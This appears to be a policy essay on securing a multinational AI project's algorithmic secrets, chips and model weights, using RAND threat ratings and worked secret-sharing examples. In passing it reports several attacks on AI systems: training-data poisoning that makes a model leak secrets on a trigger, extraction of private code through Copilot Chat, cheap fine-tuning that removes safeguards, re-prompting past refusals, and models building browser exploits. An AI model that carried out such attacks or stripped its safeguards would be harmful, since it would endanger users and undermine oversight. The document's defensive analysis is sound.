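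Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a post-training method in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training rewards the main model for answers the second model rates highly. A rival that learned this method before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, although the knowledge alone would not have given it a model.

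Inference methods make a trained model faster or cheaper to run, or improve its output. In speculative decoding, a small, quick model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write each word itself.

Each of these ideas can be stated in a sentence or two, which is enough for a competent engineer to start work. Other secrets are much bigger, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. The core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

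*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a few such ideas account for most of the progress. It attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and most of the rest to the finding about model size and data. Somebody could explain both ideas in one conversation. The percentages are rough, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

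Knowing what failed is also useful, because it saves a rival from repeating expensive experiments. This knowledge is easy to pass on without copying any documents.

### What RAND asked 20 experts

RAND published the study in July 2026. Its 20 experts included four security engineers, four heads of security and three specialists in human intelligence (getting information by recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people). Only one was an AI researcher. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. They rated how feasible each attack would be for five grades of attacker and how well defences would work. RAND then compared the two sets of ratings to see where its proposed defences were too weak or too strong.

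The study lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's 2024 report on weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere
- elicitation, or drawing out information in a seemingly innocent conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets when something triggers it.

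Most of these would not work for stealing weights, because a terabyte file is too large to capture in a photograph. But a photograph of a whiteboard may capture a whole algorithmic method.

The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern. They also judged several attacks feasible even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000, including tricking employees, using exposed passwords and exploiting what former staff know. These ratings are opinions rather than counts of real thefts, and a panel with three human-intelligence specialists and one AI researcher might be expected to emphasize spying. But the basic reasoning is sound, because someone who knows a secret that is short enough to explain in conversation can reveal it by talking.

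Four properties decide how hard a secret is to protect. Small, simple ideas are harder to guard than large systems, and a secret is more exposed if many people need it for their work. Where it is kept also matters, since code, slides and memories are open to different attacks. Finally, outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a model's answers or speed. A thief would pay more for a method that transfers well to other models and stays ahead of what others discover for longer.

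A joint project's greatest weakness would be the number of people who need access. That number is already rising quickly at private companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

### What the secrets are worth to a host

Whoever steals a method can use it in every model they build afterwards, given enough chips, data and engineers, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more valuable than any single model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

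Researchers often measure the value of methods through effective compute, which is a developer's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer with a one-year lead gets three times as much out of each chip.

Suppose a joint project has 100 units of compute, and the past year's methods triple the effective compute of whoever has them. A host seizes the 20 units on its territory, and the other partners keep 80. If only the partners have the methods, the host has 20 units of effective compute against their 240, a ratio of 1 to 12. If the host has the methods too, it has 60 against 240, or 1 to 4.

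That is also the ratio of their chips. Sharing every secret ends the partners' lead in methods but not in hardware. The 1946 consultants similarly expected to share atomic knowledge while balancing the plants among countries. So spreading the chips still protects the partners, as long as the project owns most of the chips that matter.

If the host has another 100 units in its own national data centres, it starts with 120 against the partners' 240. With the secrets, it has the equivalent of 360 and takes the lead. Members with large AI programmes of their own therefore have the most to gain from the project's methods, and they are also the members a project would most want to include.

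The threefold rate comes from language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, for which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate, the newest, is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It combines four earlier estimates and gives most weight to the falling cost of running models rather than training them. One of its sources, *The Price of Progress* (2025), puts the gain at about threefold for open models after allowing for cheaper hardware.

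Estimates for training tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a gain of about ninefold a year among the models with the best methods, with a range from 3 to 40. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

| Yearly gain from methods | Source of the rate | Host without the secrets, against partners | Host with the secrets, against partners |
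|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 20 to 120 | 30 to 120 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli's central estimate | 20 to 200 | 50 to 200 |
| 3-fold | Historical rate, 2012–2023 | 20 to 240 | 60 to 240 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for training | 20 to 800 | 200 to 800 |

The partners' fourfold advantage in chips matters more than a one-year lead in methods at the lower rates, but less at the tenfold rate, which makes protecting the methods more important.

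The host might gain less than the table suggests. Ho argues that much of the measured progress may come from better training data, which a host would have to copy or recreate. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. In the experiments Ho describes, replacing the LSTM with the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a small run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. If every method behaved like that, a host with a quarter of the partners' compute would get only about 1.7 times as much from each chip when the partners got three times as much. The host would then reach 34 units instead of 60. That estimate is probably too low, because most of the other improvements in those experiments helped about equally at every size.

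### A staff drawn from many countries

A host country could get the methods without seizing anything, because its citizens would work on the project legitimately and learn them on the job. Some would later go home, join a national laboratory and use what they knew, perhaps without realising that any of it was secret.

Others might face pressure. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, threats against relatives and training an agent to win a sensitive job. In a joint project, a government might be able to place an agent without deception, because member governments would probably nominate some of the staff. A government also has more influence than a foreign spy agency over citizens whose families, pensions and future careers are in its territory.

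Even when each employee is very trustworthy, the combined risk of a leak is substantial. If 500 people know a method, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on in a given year, there is a 39% chance that at least one does.

Splitting a key among the partners can protect a weight file because a computer can use the weights without anyone reading them. This doesn't solve the problem for algorithmic secrets, since researchers have to understand a method to improve it or to work out why a training run is failing. The partners could require several countries to approve opening a document, but researchers who read it would still know what it said afterward.

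Some methods can be partly hidden inside software. An operator could run a finished training program without seeing how it works, so fewer people would need to know the methods. The people who write the program would still know them, and they are the ones a foreign government would most like to hire.

### Dividing the knowledge

RAND's central defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups their work requires. Its report defines five insight security levels, matched to the same five grades of attacker as the levels for weights. To show how compartments tighten, the report uses the example of a researcher on a data team who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data.

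| Level | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the whole recipe in a repository open to every employee who can log in. |
| 2 | The head of the recipe team decides what she needs and sends a summary. |
| 3 | A colleague with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs the transfer. |
| 4 | Two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a mark that would identify it if it leaked. Each team's files have separate encryption keys. |
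| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe. Staff hand over the summary on removable media after a security review. |

At Level 5, a spy who breaks into all of the data team's computers learns nothing about the recipe beyond those summaries. The spy would need a separate operation against each compartment.

Compartmentalizing knowledge makes it somewhat divisible, as plutonium was. If the 500 employees work in ten separate groups of 50, the chance that at least one person talks is still 39%, but anyone who talks can give away only their own group's methods. Each group has about a 5% chance of a leak.

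AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest one team's secret code to a member of another team. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use GitHub Copilot Chat to extract source code and passwords from private repositories. At Level 4, RAND would ban code assistants that don't run locally, but even a local one would need the same access limits as the person using it.

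Strict compartments hinder research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. The first two levels cause little friction, but it becomes noticeable at Level 3. At Level 4, employees face limits on travel and remote work and have to report relationships. At Level 5, they may have to live on site. RAND's experts agreed that compartments were essential, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the loss of productivity. Belfield expects strict security at a US-led allied project to severely hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research, and adds that secrecy can prevent proper debate about facts and decisions.

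The study doesn't estimate how much slower research would be, so partners would have to guess whether protecting a one-year lead would set their research back by a year. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes the field of securing algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped.

### Compartments by country

The closest substitute for geographic balancing would be to give each country a different compartment of the research. One might develop ways of cleaning data, another the model's architecture, a third post-training and a fourth inference. A host country that questioned all of its own citizens would then learn roughly a quarter of the methods.

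One of RAND's Level 5 rules restricts the most sensitive methods to people cleared under a single national system and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. A set of national teams could comply with this rule, which a mixed international team can't do.

Dividing the value equally would be much harder. If four compartments contributed equally to a threefold gain, a host with one of them would go from 20 units of effective compute to about 26. But if one compartment held 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, as the transformer did in the experiments above, its host would reach about 44. The partners also couldn't know in advance which team would make the next big discovery.

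The project also has to bring methods together when it uses them. A country that cleans data can send the finished data abroad and keep its technique at home. But the architecture and training code have to run on the training cluster, and the inference methods have to run wherever the model does. Unless something hides the code from the country hosting the training cluster, that country gets the methods from several compartments at once.

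National teams would also create a problem that mixed teams avoid. If only one country's citizens understand a component, the other partners can't easily check it for hidden flaws, and they lose the expertise if that country leaves. The partners could train a backup team in another country, but then two governments would have access to the secret.

Finally, the people who decide how the parts fit together would need to know something about all of them. Even a well-divided project would probably need a few such people, and their governments would have an obvious reason to approach them. The project could choose them from countries with too few chips to do much with the methods. But as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a taker without the resources to use a secret can still sell it to someone who has them.

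## What a copy is worth without the other sites' chips

A copied model needs chips to run on, and the partners can divide the chips among countries. So spreading the chips might still achieve what the consultants of 1946 wanted from spreading reactors, even if every host can copy the model.

### Five equal sites

Suppose a project has 10,000 accelerators in each of five countries and needs 20 to run one copy of its model. One of those countries seizes the site it hosts and gets past the encryption.

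| | Host | Other four partners together |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Complete | Complete |
| Accelerators | 10,000 (20%) | 40,000 (80%) |
| Copies running at once | 500 | 2,000 |
| Time to repeat a training run that took all five sites 100 days | 500 days | 125 days |

If a host country seizes one of five equal sites, it has the same model as the other four but can run only a quarter as many copies as they can together. With N equal sites the ratio is 1 to N − 1, as it would be for plutonium divided equally among them.

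The ratio would probably get worse for the host over time. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if it regulated frontier AI to a certified standard. A state that had just seized an international data centre would presumably lose its certificate. If the partners doubled their chips over the next year while the host added none, the ratio would fall to 1 to 8. It might fall sooner if the partners could disable the seized chips remotely.

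A host that copies the weights secretly gets no extra chips, because the site keeps working for the project. The host avoids sanctions but has to run its copy on machines it already owns.

### Where the ratio protects

Having four times as many copies is an advantage in work that can absorb them, such as writing software for a whole economy. Even a developer that has its own model's weights can run short of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

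The ratio also affects the next training run. If both sides train for the same number of days, the partners' run can be four times as large. Belfield thought training compute could increase another 10,000-fold between GPT-4, released in 2023, and 2030. That is about 3.7-fold a year, so a host with a quarter of the partners' compute would be roughly a year behind in the size of run it could do.

There is some evidence that being cut off from new chips would hold back the host's models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Both time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so a country cut off from new chips would improve its models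 more slowly. But they assume that progress in methods depends on spending on compute, which rules out a surge of progress from better software alone.

### Work that needs only a few copies

For some purposes, 500 copies are as good as 2,000. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone may download, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and the model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model produced working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

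The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similarly low costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on a simulated corporate network. Breaking through the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. But a thousand attempts at $85 each would cost $85,000, which any government can afford.

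Adding more sites doesn't solve this. If the project spread the same 50,000 accelerators over 50 countries, each host could still run 50 copies, which may be enough for a hacking unit. It would help if the partners first used their larger number of copies to find and repair flaws in their own software. But as the Firefox attacks show, attackers can learn from a published repair and target users who haven't installed it yet. Someone designing a biological weapon would likewise need a few good answers more than many, although they would also need a laboratory.

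Developers train models to refuse such requests, but undoing that training takes almost no compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which further training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

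If the partners' main worry is a single catastrophic misuse, then, dividing the chips does very little for them.

### Chips outside the project

A host with enough national chips can make up for the partners' lead in chips, even if its methods are no better than theirs. If the project's chips again total 100 units and the host seizes 20, it needs another 60 of its own to match the partners' remaining 80. It needs more if the partners also have national chips.

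Countries differ widely in how much AI computing capacity they have. Gomes cites Epoch AI data from 2025 in which the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Suppose every country gave a fifth of its capacity to a joint project, which then divided it equally among five sites, including one in the United States and one in China. Each site would have 4% of the world total.

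- If the United States seized its site, it would have 64% of world capacity (60% national, 4% seized), against 36% for everyone else combined.
- If China seized its site, it would have 16%.
- If a host with 1% of world capacity seized its site, it would have 4.8%, nearly all of it from the seizure.

The siting plan works well against China and the small host but does almost nothing to restrain the United States, which was already ahead. For the American total to fall below half after a seizure, the project would have to own at least 45% of the world's capacity. Governments would have to hand over a large part of their private industry to reach that share, so chip balancing is much more plausible as a restraint on small and medium-sized hosts than on the leader.

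### How fast a stolen model ages

A stolen model loses value as the partners build better ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, a host that copied the leading model on the day it appeared would be about 7 points behind after six months, close to the roughly 8-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

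The host can slow this down by training its copy further. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. It was the July model with new post-training, Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. A host with competent engineers could try the same with stolen weights, without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

An old model also gets cheaper to run, and a dangerous one doesn't become safer with age. Gomes cites a fall in hardware costs of about 30% a year, which would cut the price of the machines needed to run one copy to around a third after three years.

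If the partners agreed to stop training larger models for safety reasons, a stolen copy of their best model would hardly become outdated, which is awkward for projects meant to slow AI down.

### What a thief gains over a free download

Any government can already download a good model legally, so the value of a stolen one depends on how far ahead it is of the free ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Epoch AI makes similar comparisons for general ability and hacking, and AISI does so for hacking alone.

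| What was compared | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

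If a joint project's model were only as good as the best public closed model, a host that copied it would have it roughly three to seven months before a free equivalent appeared, a modest gain for breaking a treaty. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so this head start has been shrinking, at least on hacking.

These numbers depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This may be because some developers tune their models to the public tests. The gap can also vanish on a single task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed American models on a benchmark for finding known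 security flaws. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking overall than the strongest closed American models.

The gap is a much poorer guide to how long a thief would stay ahead with a model that nobody has released. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a project used its best model internally for six months before any public model matched it, and open-weight developers then took another three months, a thief would gain nine months instead of three. A joint project with most of the world's chips might be further ahead than any company is today. It might also have absorbed the companies that now compete to catch up, in which case a free equivalent might not arrive as soon as usual.

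### Copying a model through its answers

Open-weight developers may be able to stay close behind closed models partly because they can learn from those models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The developer never has access to the strong model's weights, so securing them doesn't prevent distillation.

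In January 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, openly distilled its own R1 model. It used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train six smaller models, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, which became much better at mathematical reasoning. Distillation without permission is harder to document. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation is specific, but Anthropic competes with all three companies and was reporting from its own logs.

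Text also takes up far less space than weights. If each of those exchanges ran to 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words. A connection capped at one megabit a second could carry that much text in nine days, but would need about six months to carry a 2-terabyte model.

A member of a joint project wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, because its ministries and companies would be using the model every day. The project could limit the number of questions, look for signs of bulk collection and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Gomes also lists watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern to a model's output and might later help show where a student model's training data came from. But a host that ran the model in its own building might be able to save the answers before anyone counted them.

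Distillation has limits too, because the host needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on. The student learns only what the collected answers cover, and it usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher. I expect a determined member would get a useful imitation this way, though it is unclear how far distillation, rather than the followers' own research, explains why the gap between open and closed models is narrow.

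### When AI speeds up the research

A lead of a few months is worth more if progress is getting faster. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examine internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on performance data, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

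The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

If the central estimate is right, a six-month lead now represents what used to be a year of progress. A host that copied the newest model would skip twice as much work as before, but its copy would also become outdated twice as fast if the partners kept making progress.

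The host could use the copy for its own research and try to keep up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so research effort is proportional to √(labour × compute). If AI does nearly all the labour, the seizing host has a quarter of the partners' labour and a quarter of their compute, and so a quarter of their research effort. If people still did most of the labour and both sides had equally good staff, the host would have half the partners' research effort. Better models then speed up research further, so the partners' lead should grow.

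People disagree about how far compute limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster, but still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The side with more chips has an advantage either way, because AIs doing research need chips to run on even if their experiments don't need many.

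But the partners' extra chips keep them ahead only if they use enough of them for research. If they used 60 of their 80 units for safety testing and public services, they would have 20 left for research, the same as a host that used its whole site for research. If the host also used 30 units of national chips for research, the partners could use only 30 units for other work before losing their lead.

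Responding to METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Partners who saw soldiers enter a data center at that point could move chips from safety testing to research within days, but they would see no reason to if the host had quietly copied the weights instead.

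## Dividing stored weights among several holders

Chips come in separate units, so partners can spread them among countries by delivering some to each. Dividing a weight file is harder, because the partners want several governments to be able to read it together but none to be able to read it alone. Secret sharing, a method from 1979, does this very well, but only while nobody is using the model.

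The usual arrangement is to encrypt the weights with one random key, typically 256 bits long, and then divide the key among n holders by k-of-n secret sharing. Each holder keeps one piece, called a share. Any k holders can combine their shares to rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends encrypting a joint project's weights and giving parts to each founding member, for instance by Shamir's scheme.

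Shamir started from a puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists, but no fewer, must be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even requiring three of five people would take ten locks and six keys each. Shamir's solution was to encode the secret in a curve instead of using locks.

### A 3-of-5 example

Many parabolas pass through any two given points, but a third point determines the curve. The dealer, who creates the shares, can therefore hide the secret as the curve's height at x = 0 and give each holder the height at a different x.

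Suppose the key is 42. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and forms f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x². All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 7 + 3 = 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 42 + 14 + 12 = 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 42 + 21 + 27 = 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 42 + 28 + 48 = 118 | 21 |
| 5 | 42 + 35 + 75 = 152 | 55 |

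Holders 1, 2 and 3 can rebuild the key by calculating 3(52) − 3(68) + 90 = 42. The same multipliers work for any parabola because they cancel the x and x² terms: 3(1) − 3(2) + 3 = 0, and 3(1) − 3(4) + 9 = 0. Other groups of three use different multipliers. For example, holders 3, 4 and 5 calculate 10(90) − 15(21) + 6(55) = 915, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97.

Holders 1 and 2 can't recover the key by themselves. From their shares they can work out that holder 3's share must be the key plus 48, but they know neither number. If the key were 10, the third share would be 58, and the curve 10 + 55x + 84x² would fit both of their shares. Every possible key from 0 to 96 has exactly one such curve, and the dealer was equally likely to have picked any of these curves. A faster computer wouldn't help, because two shares contain no information about the key.

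A real scheme uses a prime number larger than any 256-bit key in place of 97. Otherwise the arithmetic is the same.

### Dividing the file itself

The partners could apply Shamir's scheme directly to the weights, without encryption. Secrecy would then no longer depend on a cipher that somebody might break one day. Each share is as large as the secret, so a 2-terabyte model would need five 2-terabyte shares. Ten terabytes of storage is cheap, but every later operation on the shares would involve terabytes instead of a few bytes.

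*Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993) describes a compromise. The dealer encrypts the file, encodes it as five fragments, any three of which can restore it, and shares the key separately. Each fragment is a third of the file's size, so the 2-terabyte model takes up a total of about 3.3 terabytes. For a joint project, saving space matters less than ensuring that no holder has the whole encrypted file. A host that later obtained the key through bribery would still need fragments from two other countries.

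A cruder method gives each holder a shard, a readable part of the model itself. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much protection this offers. They removed parts of models trained on image recognition and video games, then measured how much further training it took to recover the original performance, given the full training data or a simulator of the task. The difficulty of recovery depended mainly on the type and location of the missing parameters, and less on their number.

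They thought splitting might still work for models that are very expensive to train, such as frontier models. But partners couldn't judge their safety by counting the parameters each country held, because a host with most of the layers might be able to train replacements for the rest. With secret sharing, a group of holders smaller than the threshold can't recover any of the weights, so I see no reason to use readable shards for storage.

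### What a thief has to collect

Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance of losing control of its share in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that exactly three do is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², or 0.0077%. Including the cases where four or five do, the total is about 0.008%, or roughly one in 13,000. If each holder had a full copy instead, the chance of losing control of at least one copy would be 9.6%.

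That is a large improvement, but it depends far more on independence than the figure for full copies did. Shared flaws lower the chance that at least one of several full copies gets out, but they raise the chance that three shares are stolen together.

In the table, a supplier's security device has a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes every share stored on it, on top of each holder's own 2% risk. Holders who "act together" always give up their shares at the same time, with a 2% chance of this each year. In every 3-of-5 row, the thief already has the encrypted file.

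| Arrangement | Yearly chance that the weights get out |
|---|---|
| One full copy | 2% |
| Five full copies | 9.6% |
| 3-of-5, all holders independent | 0.008% |
| 3-of-5, two holders use the same supplier | 0.04% |
| 3-of-5, two holders act together | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5, three or more holders use the same supplier | 0.51% |
| 3-of-5, three holders act together | 2% |

If three of the five holders share a supplier, the scheme is about 65 times riskier than it appears, and nearly all of the risk comes from that supplier. Giving shares to three close allies is worse, because they can open the weights whenever they agree to, and the other two holders add no security. If the United States, Britain and Australia held three of the five shares, for example, the remaining partners might reasonably regard the arrangement as a single holder.

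The partners can reduce the risk from suppliers by requiring each country to use different hardware and separately written software that follow a common standard. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rival states could jointly research cryptographic protocols for protecting large models' weights. It cites as a precedent international cryptographic standards, which let countries agree on a framework while keeping their own secure implementations.

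Alliances are harder to prevent by design, since they can change long after the partners have handed out the shares. Choosing holders who distrust one another reduces the risk of collusion, but such holders are more likely to refuse to cooperate when the project needs them.

### Refusals and lost shares

In a k-of-n scheme, any n − k + 1 holders can block use of the weights by withholding their shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it takes three holders to block use, because the other two don't have enough shares to open the weights.

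Holders can also lose their shares by accident. Requiring more shares to rebuild the weights makes theft less likely but permanent loss more likely. If each of five holders has a 2% yearly chance of losing its share for good, and the same chance of having it stolen, the risk of theft when four shares are required equals the risk of loss when two are required.

| Shares needed | Holders who can block | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough shares | Yearly chance that too few shares survive |
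|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.6% | under 0.000001% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.00008% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00008% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 1 | under 0.000001% | 9.6% |

Shamir recommended setting n = 2k − 1, where any k of the n shares can recover the secret. With five shares, any three are enough, so the scheme tolerates the loss of two shares or the theft of two. Requiring all five appeals to governments because each gets a veto, but then one fire or one government's refusal can make the model unreadable. Under the 3-of-5 rule, losing two shares also gives each remaining holder an unintended veto.

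In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research was unable to recover the result of its own online election. It had encrypted the votes and divided the key among three trustees, all of whom had to take part in the decryption. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one of them, Moti Yung, lost his part. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had evidently considered collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out.

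The association ran the election again and in future will need only two of three trustees to decrypt the results, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). A ministry could lose a key too, as these experts in cryptography did, but a joint project could not so easily repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### False shares

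A dishonest holder can refuse to hand in its share, or it can hand in a false one. Suppose holder 3 hands in 91 instead of 90. The calculation gives 3(52) − 3(68) + 91 = 43, which won't decrypt anything. But if holder 3 sees the result, it can subtract the 1 it added and learn the real key, while its partners have only the useless one. A dishonest dealer could also leave holders with a useless key by handing out shares that don't lie on one curve.

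Verifiable secret sharing catches both tricks. In a version devised by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, the dealer publishes disguised forms of the numbers that define the curve, and each holder checks its share against them. For the example above, the dealer can use powers of 16 modulo 389, which repeat every 97 steps and so match the arithmetic of the shares. The dealer publishes three numbers:

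- 16⁴² = 25
- 16⁷ = 171
- 16³ = 206

Holder 2 has the share 68 and calculates 16⁶⁸, which is 6. It then calculates 25 × 171² × 206⁴ from the published numbers and also gets 6, because multiplying powers adds their exponents and 42 + 2(7) + 4(3) = 68. If the dealer had sent 69 instead, the first calculation would have given 96, and holder 2 would have known something was wrong. When the holders rebuild the key, they can check one another's shares in the same way.

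With numbers this small, anyone could find 42 by trying every exponent. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, and no practical method is known for finding the exponent on today's computers. The published numbers reveal a little about the secret, but a later variant avoids this.

The check confirms only that the shares fit together, not that the dealer encrypted the right file or kept no copy of the key.

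### Making stolen shares useless

A thief can steal the three shares at different times. Over five years, a holder with a 2% yearly risk has about a 9.6% chance of losing control of its share, and the chance that a thief collects at least three of the five rises to 0.76%.

In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues worked out how holders can regularly replace their shares without changing or rebuilding the secret. The holders add a random curve that is zero at x = 0 to the existing curve. Adding 2x + 9x² in the example changes the five shares to 63, 11, 80, 76 and 96. The first three still give the key, because 3(63) − 3(11) + 80 = 236, or 42 modulo 97. But a thief who combines the stolen old shares 52 and 68 with the new share 80 gets 3(52) − 3(68) + 80 = 32, which is wrong.

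The holders create the new curve together. Each one picks a random curve and privately sends every other holder the value to add, so none of them knows the total. Replacing the shares every year cuts the five-year risk from 0.76% to about 0.04%, and replacing them every week cuts it to well under one in a million, because the thief then has to take three shares in the same week.

This is also the best practical reason to share the key rather than the model file. Each round takes 20 private messages among five holders. These messages total about 640 bytes for a 256-bit key, but would total 40 terabytes if a 2-terabyte model were shared directly.

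The low figures assume that each theft happens once and that the holder then regains control of its machines. Herzberg and colleagues also assume that somebody can remove an intruder, for example by rebooting the server. But a government that seizes the share stored in its own capital can keep control of the machines and receive every new share too. Holders must also erase their old shares, and nobody can check that they have. Three governments that each kept a share from the same week could rebuild the key years later.

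The technique therefore protects well against spies but poorly against holders who decide to collude. It also helps with accidents, because honest holders can work together to replace another holder's lost share without learning what it is. In a 3-of-5 scheme, they can do this as long as three good shares remain. The cryptologists' scheme required all three shares, so it could not tolerate the loss of even one.

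### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Rebuilding a key puts all of it on one machine, at least briefly, and whoever controls that machine can keep it. Krawczyk also points out that an opened key exposes everything encrypted with it, past and future. The partners therefore need a different key for every version of the model.

Threshold decryption lets the holders use a shared key without ever putting it together. In the example, anyone can encrypt a message using the published number 25, and the encrypted message comes with a helper number, c. Reading the message requires c⁴². Holders 1, 2 and 3 each raise c to the power of their own share and send in the results, which anyone can combine:

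(c⁵²)³ × (c⁶⁸)⁻³ × c⁹⁰ = c⁴²

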